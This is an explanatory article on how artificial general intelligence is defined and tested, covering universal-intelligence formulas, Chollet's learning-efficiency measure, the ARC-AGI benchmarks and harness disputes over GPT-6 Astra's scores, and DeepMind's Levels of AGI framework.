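# Definitions and tests of artificial general intelligence, and their effect on forecasts and alignment research

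## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. That phrase doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how close a match, and people who use the term often don't either. In September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that an "AGI era" was beginning and let readers choose whether it had come with this model, the last one or the next (both posts are reproduced in ASCII, *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も*, 2026). According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had already declared AGI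 once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace a human mind in almost any operation that would otherwise need one. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which Goertzel and Pennachin published under that title in 2007. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

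The two early definitions set different requirements. Gubrud's compares a system with the human brain and the work people do with it. The 2007 book's definition, which doesn't mention humans, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when its makers built it. An artificial clerk that did every office job well when it left the laboratory and never learned anything afterwards would come close to meeting Gubrud's definition but fail the 2007 book's.

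Researchers adopted the term "AGI" because they thought their field had narrowed. In the late 1990s, the best-known success in AI was Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term was meant to return the field to its original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone working on limited problems. Mitchell says the meaning of AGI later narrowed too. Because robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept cognitive ones, and later came to mean whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

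### Concept, operational definition, benchmark, threshold

Arguments about AGI often confuse four things. The concept is just the idea of a machine with human-like breadth. An operational definition gives a procedure and a result that anyone can use to decide whether the term applies; Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the classic attempt. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A threshold is the score at which someone proposes to start calling a system AGI.

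One of these can easily exist without the others. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which sharpens the concept but gives no procedure for checking whether a system qualifies. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) sets many thresholds, with named levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", but as Scientific American noted, it does not specify which tasks to use or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a system must work out without instructions, is a benchmark with no AGI threshold, and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, cautions against reading even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

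A measure can also lack a threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Lower is better, and OpenAI's figure, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. But Pachocki set no initial limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and a reader can't tell from a figure of 0.8 whether the model is generally intelligent. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage came closer to a complete definition. They listed ten very different tasks and said in advance that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

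Keeping the four apart also makes it clear what a criticism is about. When the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", she is criticizing the concept, so no better test could resolve her objection. Mitchell objects that a machine can pass the bar exam without being able to do what a person with the same mark can do. Her objection is to a benchmark, and a better one might resolve it.

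### The choices

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that defining AGI as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unstated (which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort), and that these largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. The full list has six parameters.

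**Tasks.** A definition has to specify whether physical tasks count. A test often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee, while *Levels of AGI* uses a wide range of nonphysical tasks. A chatbot without a body cannot attempt the coffee test but may do very well on the nonphysical tasks.

The **reference group** consists of the people with whom testers compare the system. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world situations require knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling. *Levels of AGI* instead uses an unskilled human for its lowest level. The choice of group matters because a system that drafts a lease better than most adults with an upper secondary education may still do it worse than nearly any property lawyer.

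**Level.** A definition that compares a system with a group of people must specify what share of the group the system has to outperform. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and rate a system on each by the percentage of the human sample it outperforms. They describe one possible system that scores above the median on all ten, and another that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. They avoid using the sample's maximum as a threshold because its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

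Most people in the comparison group would not clear even the median bar, because it requires scoring above the median on all ten faculties. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, so if the faculties were statistically independent, one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. The true share is larger, because people who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others, but it is still well short of half.

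A definition of AGI needs an **aggregation rule**, which turns many task scores into one score or verdict. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 10th on the remaining one. Its mean is about 90 and its minimum is 10, so the choice between mean and minimum can decide whether it counts as AGI. Researchers call such a mixture of very high and very low abilities a jagged profile. Ordinary wording can also imply an aggregation rule. For example, a definition that requires a system to do "most economically valuable work" allows it to fail completely at a large minority of that work.

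**Conditions.** A model takes a test through a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every developer's model alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. The choice of tools also matters, because a test of historical knowledge measures searching if the system may search the web. Burnell and colleagues want the human participants to have at least the same tools as the machine.

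A definition of AGI also has to specify how much time and what resources a system may use. A program that fixes a bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours, but both can get the same accuracy score. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent machine shouldn't need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. The definition should also state whether one success is enough or whether the system must succeed, say, nine times out of ten, because the same system can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

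**Model or system.** Testers can try to judge the bare model, or they can judge the whole product, including its instructions, tools and any other models it calls on. Burnell and colleagues favour the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose its inner workings and partly because nobody deploys the bare model. They admit that the same model then counts as more or less intelligent depending on the software around it. Testers also still have to decide what belongs to the system. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof of a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An unreleased internal model had produced the argument, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The AGI Society reasonably concluded that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

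Together these choices can reverse a verdict on the same system. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, human mental testing and efficiency of learning, and it could not be settled under the economic definitions for lack of evidence that the systems replace workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. It does show that the families measure different quantities, and that measuring any one of them better won't make the families agree.

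### Superintelligence, transformative AI and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The early AGI researchers expected it to follow AGI because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls an "arbitrary point". People now partly conflate the two ideas. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness.

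Musser treats generality and level of performance as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely hold a conversation, but they would attempt almost anything a user put into words, and for that reason Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. The distinction is useful even if one rejects their conclusion. It explains how informed people could disagree so completely about the same chatbot, since they were judging it on different dimensions.

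Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. The term therefore covers a different set of systems from the other two. It might include a narrow system that made energy almost free, but exclude a machine with every human ability if running it cost more than employing the people it could replace.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It concerns how a system tends to behave, while the definitions of AGI above concern its capabilities.

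### Why one definition rarely serves two purposes

The ten-faculty profile by Burnell and colleagues is useful for research because it shows where a system is weak and can be revised as they learn more. They call it a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it. The same features make it unsuitable for a contract. Two companies whose rights change on the day AGI arrives need a yes-or-no answer, a date, and wording that doesn't change after they sign. They also need a judge who doesn't profit from the verdict. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which outsiders have reason to distrust even if it is technically sound. Regulators must also choose one meaning of AGI for a law. The computer scientist Pei Wang considers it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits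 every definition.

Forecasters need a question whose answer outsiders can check by a stated date, so a crude criterion is better than a subtle one if only the crude one will be measured. At present the profile would make a poor forecasting question. According to the paper that proposes it, existing benchmarks are insufficient to run it reliably, with large gaps in metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. A question can just as easily fail in the opposite way, if it relies on a benchmark that is simple to score and resolves clearly, but years before anything the forecasters cared about happens.

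The minimum rule, which requires human-level ability in every faculty, can be dangerous for safety planning, even though it looks rigorous in science. Suppose a system breaks into computer networks better than any human team but has a poor memory for events. Under this rule it isn't AGI, so anyone waiting for AGI before taking precautions would not yet have taken them. Planners need a warning about the particular ability that does the harm, early enough to act on it. They also need to know what the system is inclined to do with that ability, which Burnell and colleagues treat as a separate matter that their profile does not measure.

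## Tests of how efficiently a system learns

If a definition of AGI lists tasks, a developer can train a system on them, and the system may then do well on those tasks but badly on everything else. One line of research therefore tries to measure how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for. This research began with a formula that nobody can compute exactly, and its best-known tests are now the ARC-AGI puzzles and small video games.

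### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by the reward it can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. An agent is anything that chooses actions and gets observations and rewards back, so the definition covers people and animals as well as programs. The formula is

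Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ is the sum over all environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of program length. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

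The weights have to shrink because a sum over infinitely many environments could otherwise grow without limit. Legg and Hutter give less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe, citing Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. An environment that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take pages in another.

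Suppose only two environments exist, a maze and a card game. Agent A scores 1 in the maze and 0 in the card game, and agent B scores 0.6 and 1. On a reference machine where the maze takes 2 bits and the card game 5, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A's weighted total is 0.25 and B's is 0.6/4 + 1/32, or about 0.18, so A ranks as more intelligent. On another machine, which has commands for shuffling and dealing, the maze takes 5 bits and the card game 2. A's total falls to 0.03 and B's rises to 0.27, which reverses the ranking although neither agent has changed.

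This effect is limited because, for any two reference machines, a fixed number of extra bits is enough to translate programs from one to the other, so K can't differ by more than that number. In the toy case the number is three. But K is an exponent, so a difference of three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight. A translator between two real programming languages is far longer than three bits, so the weights could differ by much more.

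Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any policy a computer can follow, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could. Such a machine gives very short programs, and so large weights, to environments in which any departure from the policy ends all reward for ever. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise expected reward under weights of this kind, can fail for the same reason. If the weights make it seem likely that moving would end all reward, AIXI stays still for as long as doing so brings a little reward.

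These reference machines are contrived, so a sensible one might not rank a stone above a person, but the formula can't exclude such rankings by itself. Someone has to decide which machines are sensible, and there is no generally accepted criterion for that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent by its decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights, which leaves weighting by program length as one choice among many.

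Another objection, often the first people raise, is that nobody can compute K. Knowing that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, including whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program stops. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". They approximate it by drawing environment programs at random, with short programs more likely to be drawn, and averaging an agent's reward over the sample. This doesn't require knowing K for any particular environment, so a useful estimate is possible even though an exact score isn't. Uncomputability is a smaller problem than the choice of machine, because a bigger sample doesn't help with that choice.

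The problem with weights also applies to definitions other than Legg and Hutter's. Any claim that a system is general depends on a set of tasks and how much each one counts. On this argument, a system can be an AGI only relative to a task distribution (the set of tasks together with their weights), so calling it "general" without specifying a distribution is incomplete.

Comparing two systems doesn't always require weighting the tasks. On a short list of tasks, a system that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, comes out ahead whatever the weights. This doesn't work for the set of all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter also proved, because for any two agents that behave differently, one can write an environment that rewards only what the weaker one does. The relativity argument is therefore sound, but it doesn't make all task distributions equally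 reasonable. People who ask whether a machine is as general as a human being have already said roughly which tasks they mean, and the remaining dispute is over the details.

### Skill per unit of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet restricts the tasks to the kind that people can learn, and he measures how efficiently a system acquires a skill rather than how much skill it has. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or practice data. A system can become superhuman at Go this way, but that is little evidence of how well it would play a game it had never encountered.

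Suppose two programs both win 80% of their hands at a new card game, one after 50 practice hands and the other after five million. A test of skill would score them equally. On Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, unless its programmer wrote the winning strategy into it, in which case the credit belongs to the programmer. Roughly, the measure takes the skill a system reaches on each task, gives more credit the further the task is from anything the system has met before, divides by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience, and averages over the tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't divide by prior knowledge or experience, so an agent that starts with the right answers stored gets the same V as one that works them out.

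Nobody knows how to measure the denominator, prior knowledge and experience, because there is no common unit for what a large language model has absorbed from the internet and what a 40-year-old has absorbed from life. The ARC-AGI tasks try to avoid this problem by making the denominator nearly the same for every test-taker. They use no language and rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes simple geometry and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with intent. Each task has its own rule and comes with only a few examples, so every test-taker has little experience to learn from.

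An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 score is therefore the percentage of tasks solved. It is evidence of learning efficiency only if the controls kept the system from practising on thousands of similar tasks beforehand. Most of the later history of the series concerns that condition.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 paper. Each task gives a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. It might make objects fall as if under gravity, or delete everything but the largest shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The format resembles the pattern puzzles in human intelligence tests. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

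Machines did badly for five years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of small programs assembled from handwritten parts, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third test in the series. Language models grew enormously over those five years, but this barely helped. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own parameters to the task. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress by generating a long chain of reasoning before answering. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

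The foundation says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of this kind of reasoning. It has an interest in saying so, but scores did stay flat for years and then rise suddenly. A high score may not always have the same cause, though. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company trained from scratch on ARC data only. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip, and the model solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks. Someone who saw only that score might take it for a much more general system, but it can't hold a conversation or write a program.

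ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complex, so that a test-taker has to apply several in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. The foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve all of them, and the average time rose to about 300 seconds. Cognizant's small model scored about 17%. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per task according to ARC Prize. The grand prize required 85%.

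On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, scored 91.25% using open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 90.4% in July. ARC-AGI-2 is now close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too high for a benchmark to distinguish between systems. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had said in advance, 2026 was the benchmark's last year as an official competition.

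The foundation had designed a replacement well before that, partly because scores were rising and partly because it suspected that the controls no longer worked. A developer can have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private tasks are still new, but they now resemble tasks the model has practised. The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI's colour code does.

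This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, which isn't surprising given that the public tasks have been online since 2019. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice. Even so, the exposure weakens the test, because nobody can measure how efficiently a system learned without knowing how much experience it had.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys and objects do and what counts as winning, and then win. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, lists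 the abilities the foundation hoped to test this way as exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment.

The designers tried to keep the games unlike each other. They consider two games probably too similar if a single program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This test applies the idea behind K. They also require that random play win a level no more than one time in 10,000, with exceptions for tutorials. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so that practising on the public set helps less.

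Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished on the first attempt. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. On the hardest games, up to eight of the ten players may have failed.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

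S = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. To find h, the testers rank the people who completed the level by their number of actions and take the one in the middle (the third of five, for example). If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it needs 20, it gets 25%. A level that it doesn't finish scores zero.

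Squaring the ratio penalizes a system that finds the answer by trying everything. *ARC-AGI-3* says that each level's score is capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't inflate the total, but its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of 15. An AI that plays the first two levels at human efficiency, takes twice as many actions as a human on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. The total score is the average over all games.

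To save money, the foundation stops an AI on a level after it takes five times the human number of actions. A completed level therefore earns at least about 4% on the official leaderboard, so the 1% in the example above would never appear there. Because h is based only on people who succeeded, "human level" on a hard game means the level of a fairly good player.

The scoring rule has also changed since launch. At that time, h came from the second-best of the ten players and the score for a level was capped at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then had the highest model score, 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the April revision of the paper, which uses the rule given here, Opus 4.6 has the highest score, 0.50%.

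Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition than the grid puzzles were, because each action gives the player experience with the game. The score now includes experience, which is part of the definition's denominator, and measures it the same way for people and machines. It still doesn't measure prior knowledge or computation. Only moves sent to the game count as actions, however much reasoning comes before them.

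### From 0.50% to 62.7%

*Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, the tutorial is worth 1/28 of the score. If the 55 semi-private games are about as long, a model would score 0.50% by finishing the tutorial at human efficiency in about eight of them and completing no other levels.

Scores soon rose. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months after GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, at a computing cost of about $26,000.

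The rise could mean that models had become better at learning, or that developers had started training them on games of this type. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and reported a comparison with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, where it roughly tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of this type, but can't tell what data Anthropic used.

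I think this is decent evidence that part of the gain is specific to such games, but no evidence that all of it is. One small private benchmark can't show how large that part is. Memorising solutions wouldn't have been enough, because the private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones.

Researchers also disagree over what the low early scores measured. A person sees a coloured screen, while a model may receive the same frame as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had denied this, citing a test with a harness from Duke University. With that harness, Opus 4.6's score on one public game rose from 0% to 97.1%, though it received the frames in the same form as before. So it can evidently read the frames of at least that game once someone has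 supplied a strategy. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, and it's hard to say whether perception or reasoning was at fault.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The Duke experiment also led the foundation to set strict rules about harnesses. The researchers had built their harness around three public games, and it helped greatly on some games but not at all on others. A harness can contain so much human knowledge about a test that the score largely reflects the work of the people who built it. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Its official runs gave all models the same short prompt, with no added tools or help.

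OpenAI objected that the standard conditions weren't neutral. Its models reason in text that the user doesn't see, and the official harness discarded this text after every action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two features of its own programming interface. One keeps the hidden reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long session instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official harness. This is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title describes a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

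Chollet largely conceded. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that OpenAI hadn't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between developers, but thought it tolerable if everyone reports settings and costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

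| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games and that its main handicap in the Standard harness was losing track of what it had already worked out. The odd figure in the bottom row fits this explanation. With hidden reasoning off, Astra may have reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, and so lost less than it did at the low setting, though this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting because the model didn't have to reconstruct its reasoning on every turn.

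In the Standard harness, Astra writes its notes in a terse shorthand of its own. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in a particular order. A model can recover much of its earlier thinking from notes this dense, though evidently not all of it.

The Standard harness puts every developer's model behind the same interface, so it's the right one for comparing models with each other and for following progress since March. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. I think the adapter also gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, while the Standard harness erases a model's memory after each move and leaves it only a notepad. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI ought to manage under the Standard conditions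 anyway. It might, but the foundation didn't test people under those conditions.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW itself had printed that comparison at launch. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

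The newest results show the same split. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model scored 100% in the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Standard ranking with 81.2%. These scores come from a small news site's account of the December announcement, so they call for a little more caution than ARC Prize's own table for the September model.

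Faisal also reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Entrants had to work offline, with one graphics processor and nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. Tufa Labs' score isn't comparable with Astra's, because entrants built their systems for the benchmark and played the fully private games. It does show that a system can earn most of the possible score without a frontier model.

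### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a machine that could finish the games would need to explore far more than a person, and it intended its scoring rule to show this. Instead it found that once frontier models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

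So Astra has matched people on what the test measures, but ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers "any skill", and the test covers only one narrow family of skills. The games have fixed rules and a preset goal, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A person starting a new job faces vague goals, other people with their own plans, and mistakes that can't be undone.

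This efficiency also doesn't extend to cost. Astra's best adapter run cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 semi-private games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The difference would matter to an employer, but it isn't an objection under Chollet's definition, which doesn't take computation into account.

The foundation had announced the refusal at launch, so it wasn't changing its standard after the fact. However, the refusal means that the ARC-AGI tests can provide evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, and not that it has. In March 2026, ordinary people could do things that no model could, which was good evidence of this kind. A full score only removes that evidence. The foundation describes its purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it builds a new test whenever the old gap closes. A sceptic can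 therefore always wait for the next version, though that position would become hard to maintain if the designers could no longer find anything that is easy for people and hard for machines.

They may be near that point. According to Faisal, the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. The earlier tests were persuasive because members of the public, recruited without regard to puzzle skill, could solve the tasks in minutes. If most people can't solve the new ones, a machine's failure on them won't show that it falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

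## Tests against the range of human mental abilities

Listing human mental abilities and comparing a system with people on each one tests for human-like breadth more directly than a set of games does. Google DeepMind has published two such frameworks, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has led work on a third. The three frameworks differ in which people they compare a system with and whether they add up the results, and these choices can change the verdict on the same system.

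### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions, from Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and set out requirements for a better one. The definition should be based on what a system can do, whether or not the system is conscious or works like a brain. It should require a system to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. A system that could do the tasks should qualify even if nobody deploys it. The tasks should be ones people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than the usual benchmarks. The definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the end.

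Their framework has five levels of AI performance, which apply separately to narrow and general systems. (Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, such as calculator software.)

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
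| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

These ratings date from September 2023. A revision of the paper two years later kept them but renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", to match the wording of Google DeepMind's safety plan.

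Above the Emerging level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Under the rule, an Expert system should outperform 90% of the people who can draw, which is a much higher standard.

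To count as general at some level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore "Emerging AGI" overall. Their table also lists language models as Competent narrow AI for the tasks they do best. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only the narrow rating and takes it to mean that Morris and colleagues denied the models any level of AGI.

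Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high share of tasks, though probably not 100%. They leave open the figure and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They describe what a good benchmark would be like but don't offer one. Testers would keep adding new tasks, and would credit a system with a level once its remaining failures were too peculiar to matter in practice. Showing that a system falls short would be easier, because a tester would only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Aguilera Briones rates the framework as only partly operational and notes that it has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, so whoever maintains it has discretion over choices that could decide a system's rating.

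Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to dividing AI systems into narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects depends on knowing how general it is. Morris and colleagues partly agree. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, but their table has only two columns for it, narrow and general. A system that could do all of a law firm's paperwork and nothing else wouldn't fit well in either.

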